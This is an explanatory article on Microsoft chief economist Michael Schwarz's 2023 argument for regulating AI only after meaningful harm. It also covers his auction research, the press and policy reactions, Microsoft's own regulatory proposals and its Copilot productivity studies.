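# Michael Schwarz's call to regulate AI only after real harm appears

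## Schwarz's career and what he said in Geneva in May 2023

On 3 May 2023 Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, told a World Economic Forum panel in Geneva that people with bad intentions would use artificial intelligence (AI) to do real damage. He said governments would have to regulate AI, but should not do so until it had caused some meaningful harm.

Schwarz was arguing for *ex post* regulation, in which a government adopts rules or penalties after a technology has caused observable harm. The alternative, *ex ante* regulation, applies before anyone has observed harm, usually through licences or required tests. For example, a company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it.

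### Career

Schwarz holds a master's degree in physics from the University of California at Davis and a doctorate from Stanford's Graduate School of Business, completed in 1999. He has no undergraduate degree. According to Microsoft's profile of him, he began his career on the faculty of Harvard's economics department, then moved to Yahoo, where he ran the economics research unit and helped design the marketplaces in which Yahoo sold advertising. He then spent six years at Google, where he led the team that built Waze Carpool, a marketplace for shared car journeys, became chief scientist of Waze, and finally served as chief economist of Google Cloud, which rents computing to customers. He left Google for Microsoft.

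He still appears to hold the Microsoft post. *Monday Evening Keynote* (2025), the transcript of a talk he gave at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference, introduces him as corporate vice president and chief economist, and Microsoft listed him under the same title in September 2026. Frank Nagle, whom Microsoft's *AI Economy Institute* names as "Chief AI Economist", has a separate job in a different part of the company.

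Schwarz's job as Microsoft's chief economist is mainly commercial, though it touches on public policy. His office forecasts demand so that Microsoft knows how much computing capacity to build, advises on prices and discounts for products such as Windows and the Azure cloud service, and designs marketplaces. It also works on antitrust questions and helps the sales organisation deal with governments and large customers. When Preston McAfee took the same job in 2014, his duties included some help with government relations, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Hires Former Google Exec as Chief Economist* (2014). Schwarz came to the job as a specialist in auctions.

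### The auction papers

Schwarz's best-known research is on how search engines sell advertising. When someone searches for "Hawaii", a travel agent may pay to have a link appear beside the ordinary results. The page has only a few slots for such links, and the higher ones attract more clicks, so the search engine auctions them. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) gave the first full analysis of the auction format that Google and Yahoo had adopted. Google earned over 98 percent of its $6.14 billion revenue in 2005 from these auctions.

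Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click. The search engine gives the top slot to the highest bidder, the second slot to the next, and so on down the page. For every click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below it. This format replaced one that the company Overture introduced in 1997, in which advertisers paid their own bids. Under the older format, advertisers kept making small changes to their bids. One would bid $2.01 to secure a slot, a rival would bid $2.02, and the first would go to $2.03, so both had reason to buy software that changed bids faster than a person could. Google introduced the second-price rule in 2002, and Yahoo later adopted it.

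Google's advertising materials linked its auction to the Nobel Prize-winning theory of William Vickrey. In a Vickrey auction for a single object, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Edelman and colleagues showed that this is no longer the best strategy in Google's auction when there are several ad slots.

In a simple example, three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and compete for two slots on a page. The top slot brings 200 clicks an hour and the lower one 199. If all three bid their true values, the first advertiser wins the top slot, pays $4 a click and gains ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the lower slot, pays $2 a click and gains ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592 an hour. But if the lower slot brought only 100 clicks an hour, the $3 bid would gain only $800, and the advertiser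 would do better to bid its true value. An advertiser therefore has to know something about the slots and its rivals before it can choose a bid.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which extends Vickrey's idea to several objects, would restore honest bidding by charging each advertiser for the loss its presence causes the others. In the version of the example with 200 and 100 clicks, the first advertiser pushes the second down a slot and the third off the page. Each loses 100 clicks, worth $4 apiece to the second advertiser and $2 apiece to the third. The first advertiser therefore pays $600, against $800 under the search engines' rule if everyone bids honestly. But Edelman and colleagues proved that when advertisers adjust their bids to one another, the search engines' auction has a stable outcome with exactly the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. Among the stable outcomes in which no advertiser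 would gain by trading places with the one above it, this one earns the search engine the least.

The final version of the paper, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* (2007), won a Game Theory Society prize in 2013 for work spanning game theory and computer science. In 2018 it won a "Test of Time" award from a group within the Association for Computing Machinery.

Schwarz's other major paper on the subject reports a field experiment at Yahoo. It dealt with reserve prices, the lowest prices at which a seller will sell. Yahoo's reserve price had risen by trial and error from 1 cent a click in 1998 to 10 cents in 2003, and it was the same for every search term. Auction theory gives a formula for the best level. If F(r) is the probability that an advertiser values a click at less than r, and f(r) is the density of values at r, the seller should choose the r at which

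r − (1 − F(r)) / f(r) = 0.

If bidders' values are spread evenly between zero and one dollar, F(r) = r and f(r) = 1, so the best reserve price is 50 cents. With one slot and two bidders, this reserve raises the seller's expected revenue from about 33 cents to 42 cents. With six bidders it makes almost no difference, because competition already keeps the price up. A reserve price matters much more when there are several slots, since two bidders who are each sure of getting a slot have little reason to bid against each other.

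Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, an early version of the study, described how Yahoo used the formula. For each of 461,648 search terms, the company used several weeks of bids to estimate how much advertisers valued a click, then calculated the best reserve price. The median was 20 cents, and for a tenth of the terms the figure was 72 cents or more. Yahoo set the new prices roughly halfway between the old 10 cents and the calculated optimum, because moving halfway was expected to capture most of the gain and a reserve price that was too high could lose more money than one that was too low. It randomly assigned about 95 percent of the terms to the new prices and kept the other 5 percent at the old price as a control group. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared how revenue changed in the two groups between 30 days in May and June 2008 and 30 days in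 August.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023) reported in the *Journal of Political Economy* version, which has the same title, that revenue rose substantially under the new reserve prices. In 2008, Yahoo's president, Sue Decker, told investors that these prices were probably the most important of several changes behind an 11 percent rise in revenue per search.

In this work Schwarz judged a rule by its measured financial effect. In Geneva he asked for AI laws to be judged in much the same way, although a legislature can rarely keep a control group or test a law on a small scale first.

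### Spring 2023

The panel met at a time of worry about AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, in November 2022, and its rapid spread had drawn governments' attention to generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content on request). Microsoft had a large stake in what governments decided. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more in 2021, and in January 2023 it committed a further $10 billion. It had also built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. An open letter in March called for work on the most advanced systems to stop for six months, and its more than 25,000 signatories included academics and former executives (Prakash, *Microsoft's chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be 'used by bad actors'*, *Fortune*, 2023). Two days before the panel, the *New York Times* published an interview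 with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind these systems, who had just left Google. He said he could not see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. The day after the panel, US Vice President Kamala Harris was due to meet the chief executives of Microsoft, Alphabet and OpenAI to discuss the risks.

Schwarz spoke at the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit, in a 45-minute session at 9 a.m. titled "Growth Hotspots: Harnessing the Generative AI Revolution" (World Economic Forum, 2023). CNN anchor Zain Asher moderated. According to the World Economic Forum, the other speakers were Nicole Sahin of Globalization Partners, Mihir Shukla of the software company Automation Anywhere, and Gevorg Mantashyan, Armenia's first deputy minister of high-tech industry. The session was about growth, and regulation was one of the questions that came up.

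### The argument

The Sociable's *'We shouldn't regulate AI until we see meaningful harm'* (2023) printed the longest extracts from Schwarz's remarks. His starting point was that "clearly, we have to regulate" AI. He called his philosophy very simple: lawmakers should avoid throwing out the baby with the bathwater and should not work from "abstract principles".

Schwarz was "quite confident" that bad actors would use AI and that it would cause real damage. His examples of bad actors were spammers and people who want to manipulate elections. He told those who fear for their jobs, whom he called "paranoid", to worry about such people instead, because "breaking is much easier than building". In other words, AI doesn't need to be as capable to help someone do damage as it does to replace a skilled worker.

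He compared this danger to that of the car. Morningstar's *AI Could 'Cause Real Damage', says Microsoft's Chief Economist* (2023), a Dow Jones news service report, says he called the car a "wonderful invention" whose engines still cause thousands of deaths. He hoped that AI would never become as deadly as the internal combustion engine. The comparison puts AI among the technologies that people accept despite serious and permanent harm because they value the benefits.

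Schwarz then said that "we shouldn't regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm", the remark that made the news. He added that the harm had to be actually happening, not in "imaginary scenarios". Asher interrupted to ask, "You mean, wait until we see harm before we regulate it?" Schwarz said yes, explaining that nobody could predict where the problems would be.

Schwarz's call to wait depends on this premise. He had just made a prediction about spammers and elections, so he cannot have meant that nothing about the future of AI can be foreseen. The most natural reading is that he thought one could foresee who would do harm, and roughly to whom, but not the form of the harm in enough detail to write a good law against it. He said there has to be "at least a little bit of harm" for people to see what the real problem is.

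Schwarz used driver's licences as his example. He said governments first required them after "many dozens of people" had died in car accidents, and were right to wait that long. If they had required licences when there were two cars on the road, he said, they would have "completely screwed up" the regulation. His argument is more about what legislators know than about the burden of regulation. When there are only two cars, a legislator does not yet know whether the trouble will come from untrained drivers, bad brakes or the state of the roads.

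Schwarz also thought it absurd, on a planet of eight billion people, to regulate anything that had not caused somebody at least a thousand dollars of damage. He treated that amount as the minimum for discussing regulation, not as enough to justify a law, and he did not say how much harm above it would count as "meaningful." His own examples range from a thousand dollars of damage to dozens of deaths, so a government following his advice would have to choose a threshold between the two.

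Even after harm has appeared, a rule is justified under Schwarz's test only if the harm it prevents is worth more than the benefits it blocks. As an example of a rule that fails this test, he gave one that prevents a thousand dollars of harm but deprives people around the world of a million dollars of benefit.

The cost-benefit test does not itself require regulators to wait for harm, although Schwarz combined the two ideas under the heading of efficiency. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that some use of AI will cause $50 million of damage, and that a rule costing $1 million in lost benefits would prevent it. The expected harm is $5 million, so the rule passes the test before anyone has suffered a loss. Regulators have to wait only if they have no usable estimate of the chance or of the damage, which is what Schwarz claimed about AI. Someone who accepted his arithmetic but was less pessimistic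 about forecasts could still favour early regulation.

Schwarz's advice to wait was for lawmakers. He did not tell companies to hold back their own precautions, and he said Microsoft was working on guardrails for its AI tools, Baschuk reported for Bloomberg in *AI 'will cause real damage,' Microsoft chief economist warns*. The only specific kind of law Baschuk reported him warning against was direct regulation of training sets, the collections of text and other data from which an AI system learns. Schwarz said that would be "pretty disastrous", and if Congress were to make such decisions, "good luck to us". A rule on training data is a clear case of regulation before harm, because it governs how a company builds a system that nobody has used yet.

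### The headlines and the full statement

Most readers saw a shortened version of these remarks, and which half of the argument they saw depended on the outlet. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023) appeared about an hour after the session ended and led with the warning, as did the headlines at *Fortune* and Morningstar. The next day, The Sociable's headline led with his call to wait for real harm before regulating. Readers of the first three headlines could have taken Schwarz for a worried insider like Hinton, while readers of The Sociable's could have taken him for an opponent of regulation.

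Schwarz accepted regulation in principle. Baschuk reported his view that AI "clearly" needs it, and Morningstar wrote that he "welcomed" it, with the qualification that lawmakers should be careful. "Welcomed" overstates his support, because he attached two conditions, and his advice in May 2023 to a government that could not yet point to a harm was to pass no law for the time being. The Sociable's headline omits his acceptance of regulation but has the timing right.

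The quotations also differ slightly. Baschuk quotes Schwarz as "confident" about the damage, while Prakash and The Sociable quote him as "quite confident". Another difference affects the meaning. Schwarz asks whether lawmakers can regulate in such a way that the good things a rule prevents "are less important". The Bloomberg, *Fortune* and Dow Jones reports end the quotation there, leaving the comparison unfinished. In The Sociable, the good things are less important and less valuable "than the harm that we prevent".

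## The reaction, and Microsoft's own position on regulation

### Press coverage and criticism

Other outlets also put Schwarz's warning about bad actors first, and some made him sound like a supporter of quick regulation. Virtualization Review's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Execs All Warn About AI Dangers* (2023) presented his remarks as part of a "growing backlash" against unregulated AI, though it added that he wanted rules only after evidence of clear harm. AFP's *US regulator targets AI ahead of White House confab* (Chapman, 2023) left that condition out and gave his warning one sentence, directly after Geoffrey Hinton's statement that the existential threat from AI was "serious and close".

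Few experts answered Schwarz directly. Zain Asher had questioned his advice on stage. On 11 May Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, linked to the article in The Sociable and commented that the tech industry's talk about AI was "getting more unhinged by the day". Readers of the technology site Slashdot posted about a hundred comments under an extract from Baschuk's story, mostly under pseudonyms and often about other subjects, such as gun control. One commenter predicted that Microsoft would help shape the rules for AI and then use them against its competitors.

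The most prominent criticism came sixteen months later from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. In *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, an extract from his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus (2024) quoted the remark about a thousand dollars of damage as an example of companies playing down the risks of AI. He set it beside tweets from late 2022 in which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that nobody could point to any victims of the systems behind chatbots. Marcus replied that the harm had since begun. In January 2024, for instance, automated phone calls faking Joe Biden's voice had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote.

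The comparison with LeCun is unfair to Schwarz in one respect, because Schwarz had predicted harm of just this kind, while LeCun, by Marcus's account, had denied any real risk. Under Schwarz's rule, the New Hampshire calls would be a reason to start considering a law.

Marcus also compared the industry's leaders to cigarette manufacturers, who complained that the right studies had not been done even though there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. He noted that nobody can track who produces misinformation with freely available AI models. This is a more serious problem for Schwarz's rule, because if harm is hard to trace to AI, a government that waits for clear harm may still be waiting long after the harm has begun.

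A Microsoft spokesperson told Prakash that the company was optimistic about AI and expected advances in it to "solve many more challenges than they present". The spokesperson added that those who create world-changing technologies must also ensure that people use them responsibly. In the statement, Microsoft neither supported nor rejected Schwarz's advice on when to pass laws, so it was unclear whether he had described company policy.

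### Lina Khan's essay

On the day Schwarz spoke, the *New York Times* published *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, an essay by Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. The essay disputed the premise that the harm still lay ahead, though it was not a reply to Schwarz. Khan (2023) wrote that "we already can see several risks".

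Khan's clearest example was fraud. She wrote that people were already using chatbots to produce fake websites, fake consumer reviews and "spear-phishing" emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. Most of her other examples were possible harms. The few companies that control computing power and large stores of data could shut out smaller rivals, software that sets prices could help sellers collude, and systems trained on biased data could unfairly deny people jobs or housing. She gave no figures for losses, so her essay does not show that AI had passed Schwarz's thousand-dollar minimum, although a single successful fraud could exceed it.

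Khan and Schwarz were closer on remedies than the title of her essay suggests. Khan mainly promised to enforce existing laws against scammers and the companies whose tools they use. Schwarz had argued against passing new rules too early, which is compatible with prosecuting fraud under old ones. They disagreed more about training data. Khan complained that companies' collection of it was "largely unchecked", while Schwarz thought regulating it directly would be disastrous.

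Schwarz's historical example was driver's licences, while Khan's was the internet of the mid-2000s, when companies offered free services and funded them by collecting personal data. The FTC later found reason to believe that several of them had broken the law, but by then a few companies had become dominant and had established their business models. On her account, waiting has a drawback that Schwarz's example leaves out, because a late rule has to change an industry that grew up without it. She also argued that government action can help innovation. When IBM came under antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s, it began to sell its software separately from its machines, and an American software industry grew up as a result.

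Few people expected Congress to act soon anyway. Chapman reported that David Harris, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP it would be a lot to expect "any meaningful legislation about AI" from Congress.

### Brad Smith's plan of May 2023

Microsoft set out its own position on 25 May, about three weeks after the panel. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), which the company's president, Brad Smith, presented, contains a five-point plan:

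1. Governments should build on existing safety frameworks, above all the guidance on managing AI risk that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published four months earlier. Companies that sell AI to the federal government for critical decisions should have to declare that they follow it.
2. The law should require "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids and water systems.
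3. The law should give separate duties to those who run AI applications, those who develop the underlying models and those who operate the data centres. Developers of the most capable models should need a licence.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and universities and nonprofit organisations should get more access to computing power. Microsoft promised an annual report on its own practices and supported a public register of high-risk systems.
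5. Governments and companies should work together to use AI against the social problems that new technology brings.

A government would first decide which AI systems need safety brakes. Microsoft suggested starting with those that act at least partly on their own, affect large networks, deal with the physical world and could cause large-scale harm. Developers would then have to build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down, and operators would have to test it regularly. These systems could run only in licensed data centres, whose operators would be able to step in if the first brake failed. An AI tool that answers customers' questions for a power company would not need a brake, because it does not control the grid.

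Smith compared the idea to the elevator brake invented by Elisha Otis. In 1854 Otis had his elevator's cable cut in front of a crowd in New York, and the brake stopped the fall. City building codes later required such brakes.

Microsoft thought existing law was often enough for AI applications. A bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, whether or not it uses AI to decide. But the company wanted a new government agency to license the development and release of a small number of models, only the most advanced ones. A developer would tell the agency before starting a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have its own and outside experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards. Microsoft suggested that the agency initially decide which models need a licence by the amount of computing used to train them, and later by a measure of what they can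 do.

Data centres that train or run these models would need licences too. Their operators would have to check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and might have to report large uses of computing to the regulator. Microsoft also wanted AI-generated video and audio to be labelled so that the public could recognise it.

These licences conflict directly with Schwarz's advice, because they would apply to a model before anyone had used it or been harmed by it. Microsoft wrote that rules should "anticipate and get ahead of the risks". It agreed with Schwarz that AI is hard to predict, which was his reason for waiting. Microsoft reported that larger models had shown abilities nobody had predicted, and concluded that developers should have to look for dangerous ones before release. A testing requirement partly avoids Schwarz's objection, because lawmakers can require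 a search for problems without knowing what it will find. They would still have to decide what counts as dangerous and which models to test, and they could get either wrong.

Schwarz and Microsoft both accepted that governments would have to regulate AI, and both considered the benefits that a bad rule could block. Microsoft's example was the printing press, which Europe embraced and the Ottoman Empire mostly banned. Microsoft's plan left most AI models outside the licensing system, and a narrow licence of this kind could pass Schwarz's cost-benefit test if the chance of serious harm were large enough. The plan is still incompatible with his condition that harm must come before regulation.

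The plan also raised the Slashdot reader's worry. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation*, reported fears of "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, would struggle to check their customers as Microsoft proposed. Google had published a more cautious plan that week, in which it asked existing regulators to adapt their rules to AI but did not call for a new agency. Anyone applying Schwarz's test would have to count the possible damage to competition against licensing, whatever Microsoft's reasons for proposing it.

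Smith sounded closer to Schwarz a month later in Brussels. He told Pitchers (2023), in *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*, that he expected a voluntary international code for AI to become compulsory, but thought it was "good to get it right before one makes it mandatory". Both men worried about bad rules, but Smith wanted to try the rules out voluntarily first, which lets governments and companies learn without waiting for an accident.

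### The Senate testimony and Nadella at Davos

On 12 September 2023 Smith testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a framework for AI law that included licences and an independent body to oversee them. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" and supported its licensing system. He also mentioned a possible drawback, the effect on open-source models, and said the details needed more work.

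In one passage, Smith reached the opposite conclusion from the one Schwarz drew from his example of the first two cars on the road. Smith acknowledged that few AI systems yet had enough control over critical infrastructure to need safety brakes. But he told the senators not to use the small number as "an excuse for delay", because the technology was advancing quickly. He asked Congress to put guardrails in place "ahead of time".

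The two examples differ in how much damage one failure can do. A car crash kills a few people, and a government can learn from many crashes while most drivers go on safely. If an AI system that runs a power grid fails, it could affect a whole region at once, so waiting to learn from the first accident may be too harmful. Smith's case for acting early is therefore strongest for infrastructure and weaker for ordinary applications, where he relied mostly on existing law.

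Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024 that the industry had learned to think about a technology's benefits and unintended consequences together, "as opposed to waiting for the unintended consequences to show up". He added that the world would no longer put up with companies that had not thought through safety, trust and equity. The Sociable's *Microsoft CEO contradicts his own chief economist* (2024) compared these remarks with Schwarz's and called them "the complete opposite".

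That overstates the conflict. Nadella was talking mainly about how companies should develop products, while Schwarz's advice was for lawmakers. A company could test its products carefully and still ask legislators to wait. Nadella also called for regulation that would increase the benefits of AI and limit its unintended consequences, but in the remarks The Sociable quoted, he did not say when it should begin. Smith's testimony is much better evidence that Microsoft's official position differed from Schwarz's.

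### The 2025 proposal to ban state AI laws

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state laws that regulate AI, as part of President Donald Trump's budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were lobbying the Senate to pass the ban. The Guardian's *Regulation 'done properly' can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* contrasted this report with remarks by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, at a meeting of AI researchers that month.

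Horvitz said that guidance, regulation and controls could make the field go faster, and warned against "bumper stickers" claiming that regulation only slows it down. He was already worried about the use of AI for misinformation and for creating biological hazards. In April 2023 he had similarly told *Fortune* that he preferred "guiding and even regulating" AI to a six-month pause in its development, according to Prakash. If good rules make a technology more reliable and speed up its progress, as Horvitz thinks, Schwarz's cost-benefit test has to include those benefits as well as the harm prevented.

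Horvitz did not openly criticise the proposed ban, although the Guardian first reported him as saying that Trump's plan "will hold us back". The newspaper corrected the article and its headline on 24 June. The corrected version also included a statement from Fred Humphries, who runs Microsoft's relations with the US government, saying that the country must avoid 50 conflicting state approaches to AI safety. Microsoft therefore wanted federal law to override state law on the safety and security of the most advanced models, while leaving states free to act in areas they had traditionally regulated.

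That is narrower than the proposed ban, which covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Humphries's statement neither confirmed nor denied the lobbying. His position is consistent with Smith's 2023 plan as long as Congress passes a federal law to replace the state rules, because a ban without one would have left a gap in regulation.

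The ban would also have gone further than Schwarz's advice to wait for harm, because even if serious harm had appeared in the first year, states could not have passed an AI law in response. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, which became law without it.

### Microsoft's position in 2026

A year later the US government was restricting advanced models without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to give only government-vetted partners early access to its GPT-5.6 models. Both restrictions had eased by 9 July, when *Fortune* published an interview with Smith.

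Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* that Smith called the situation "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said businesses could not plan without rules. He thought the government was right to act on an urgent risk but had no tool except export control. He still wanted someone to assess the most advanced models before release, but warned against being "heavy-handed". An executive order in June had created a voluntary pre-release review but avoided the kind of licensing system Microsoft proposed in 2023.

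This episode weakens the case for waiting in a way that neither man discussed in 2023. Schwarz compared early regulation with a period in which lawmakers leave a technology alone and learn about it. In 2026, officials who saw an urgent risk acted before the harm appeared, and with no AI law to guide them, they used one meant for exports. Companies then faced government intervention without knowing the criteria for it.

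Microsoft made a further commitment in November 2026, this time a voluntary one. On 9 November the Élysée, the French president's office, published *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a joint declaration by governments and AI companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Microsoft signed it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. The signatories promised mechanisms for shutting down AI systems, external testing "where appropriate", and shared warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak.

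The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Like Smith's plan, it calls for precautions before harm occurs, but it relies on promises instead of the licences in his plan. Schwarz could support it without giving up his advice to lawmakers, since it creates no new law.

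## Schwarz on AI, productivity and jobs

### The claim in Geneva

Schwarz's cost-benefit test depends on how much good AI does, but in Geneva he described the benefit only in general terms. Whiting reports in *Growth Summit 2023* that he said mankind "ought to be better off" when AI makes people more productive, because they can produce more with less work, less toil and fewer resources. He added, "If we play it right, we'll all be better off."

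Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour of work. When it rises, a society can produce more, but the workers who become more productive do not always benefit. Suppose ten people answer 1,000 customer questions a week, and AI lets each answer 25 percent more. Their employer can answer 1,250 questions with the same staff, or 1,000 with eight people, in which case the other two need new jobs.

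Schwarz played down that risk. He called people who fear for their jobs "paranoid" and said they "shouldn't be too worried". Geoffrey Hinton was less sure. Prakash quoted him as saying, in the *New York Times* interview that week, that AI "takes away the drudge work" but "might take away more than that".

### The laboratory studies of December 2023

Seven months later Microsoft published its first overview of its own research on AI and productivity, *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts* (Cambon, Hecht and colleagues, 2023). It covered eight studies of tools built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of the studies dealt with Copilot, Microsoft's name for the AI assistants in its products. The results of one study, on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, had already circulated widely.

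Schwarz was one of the 22 authors. Microsoft's staff page *Microeconomics* lists three of the others, Sonia Jaffe, Donald Ngwe and Sida Peng, in his Office of the Chief Economist. Ngwe or Peng was a main author of five of the eight studies. Benjamin Edelman, who wrote the auction papers with Schwarz, was a main author of four. Edelman's *Biography* gives his title at Microsoft as chief economist for "Web Experiences, Strategy, and Policy".

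Seven of the studies included a comparison:

| Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 freelancers | Find information in emails and files, draft a text, summarise a meeting | Random groups with and without Copilot | Copilot saved 12 minutes on average, with no significant difference in accuracy |
| 163 freelancers | Answer questions from a company's files, emails and calendars | Random groups with and without Copilot | Copilot users were faster, with no significant difference in accuracy |
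| 57 Microsoft employees | Write an email summarising a recorded 35-minute meeting | 33 people who already had Copilot, 24 who did not | Copilot users took 26 percent of the time, but included 11.1 of 15 key details against 12.4 |
| 149 people new to security work | Answer questions about a security incident | Random half with Security Copilot | Copilot users were 44 percent more accurate |
| 95 software developers | Program a web server | Half with GitHub Copilot | Copilot users were faster |
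| 90 people recruited online | Research complex questions | AI search against ordinary search | AI users were as accurate as the others when the AI was right, but under 50 percent accurate when it was wrong |
| 62 native English speakers | Rate business emails | Copilot's rewrites against the originals | Readers rated the rewrites 18 percent clearer and 19 percent more concise |

In the timed tasks, people with Copilot took 26 to 73 percent as long as people without it. The largest time saving came from the meeting study, which has one of the weaker designs because participants' access to Copilot depended mainly on their division, and divisions may differ in other ways.

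The eighth study was a survey of 297 people who already used Copilot at work. On average they estimated that it saved them 14 minutes a day. This estimate is probably too high, because people seem to overestimate these savings. In the study of 147 freelancers, Copilot users guessed that they had saved 36 minutes, three times the true figure.

Cambon and colleagues deliberately picked tasks they expected AI to do well, and they warned that the overall gain in speed would likely be "much lower". They also declared a conflict of interest because they were Microsoft researchers studying Microsoft products. Random assignment makes it harder for such a conflict to distort results, but the company still chose which tasks to test.

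### The field experiment

In July 2024 Microsoft followed these tests with evidence from people's ordinary jobs in a second report, *Generative AI in Real-World Workplaces* (Jaffe, Shah and colleagues, 2024). Schwarz was one of its eight editors. The main study covered more than 6,000 employees at over 60 organisations. Each organisation nominated at least 100 people and gave Copilot licences to a random selection of them. Jaffe and Peng, from Schwarz's office, ran the study with Alexia Cambon and with Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research. They compared records of what people did in Microsoft's programs, without seeing the content of any email or document.

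People with a licence read 11 percent fewer emails, spent 4 percent less time on email and edited 10 percent more documents. Among the 47 organisations that had been in the study longest, licence holders attended fewer meetings at 10 organisations and more at 14, with no clear change at the other 23.

A small laboratory test in the same report suggests one reason results vary so much. Researchers gave each of 23 programmers one of two tasks, with or without GitHub Copilot. The tool cut the time needed to write new code from familiar components by 36 percent, but saved almost no time when programmers modified unfamiliar code.

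On 25 October 2024 Schwarz discussed both reports with Sylvain Leduc, director of economic research at the San Francisco Fed. According to the summary in the San Francisco Fed's *GenAI and Real-World Productivity* (2024), the gains found in the laboratory were starting to appear in real work, and AI could have a greater impact as working practices changed. The July report supports the first claim, at least for email and documents, but the second was still a forecast.

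Later versions of the field experiment gave larger estimates for email. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (January 2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues found that a licence cut the time spent reading email by 12 minutes a week, or 7 percent. They estimated that people who used Copilot each week saved about half an hour. These users also finished documents 12 percent faster.

The estimates rose again in May. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) now covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms. A Copilot licence saved workers 1.3 hours of email time a week, and those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31 percent.

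Much of the increase comes from a change in what the researchers counted. In January they measured only the time spent reading, about 2.8 hours a week. In May they counted 11.7 hours of whole email sessions, including short gaps between messages. As a share of email time, the effect of a licence rose only from 7 to about 11 percent.

The figure of 3.6 hours also assumes that only regular users saved time. To estimate the effect on them, the researchers divided the average effect of a licence by the difference in regular use between the two groups. For example, if the share of people using Copilot regularly was 36 percentage points higher in the group with licences, a 1.3-hour average becomes 1.3 ÷ 0.36, or 3.6 hours. If occasional users saved some time too, the true figure for regular users is lower. A revised version of the paper in November 2025 put the saving for users at two hours a week.

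### From saved time to economic growth

Saving 1.3 hours in a 40-hour week frees about 3 percent of a worker's time. This raises productivity only if the worker uses the time to produce something of value, which the field experiment did not measure. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that counts of emails and documents do not translate directly into productivity or business results. In the May version, Copilot users did not write significantly more documents or spend less time in meetings, and Dillon and colleagues concluded that they had not taken on new responsibilities.

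More output does not always help a business. Jaffe and colleagues describe Emma Wiles and John Horton's study of an online job market where AI wrote first drafts of job advertisements. Employers spent less time on each advertisement and posted more of them, but did not hire more people.

Economy-wide evidence also gives reason for caution. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, whose work Dillon and colleagues cite, found that widespread chatbot use in Denmark had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours. Schwarz's claim that AI makes people more productive is therefore well supported for particular tasks, but Microsoft's studies cannot show how much it adds to economic growth. They also tested the tools of 2023 and 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

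### The Atlanta keynote of May 2025

Schwarz gave the fullest account of his views on 19 May 2025, in a keynote at an Atlanta Fed conference on financial markets. He said his team's studies of software engineers had found productivity gains from low double digits to more than 50 percent. Customer service staff with their own version of Copilot improved by a low double-digit percentage on most measures. He thought the gains could be far larger if companies built AI properly into the work.

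For office workers in general, he gave a much smaller figure, a 2 percent cut in the time they spend reading email. That is below the company's published estimates. He credited Copilot's summaries of long email threads and said this saving alone could probably pay for the product, which cost companies $30 per person per month.

The January version of the field experiment makes it possible to check this. Two percent of 2.8 hours a week is about 15 minutes a month, so the saving covers the price only if an hour of the worker's time is worth at least about $120. With the 12 minutes a week that Dillon and colleagues measured, an hour needs to be worth only about $34. Schwarz's conclusion is plausible for many office workers, but his own figure supports it only weakly.

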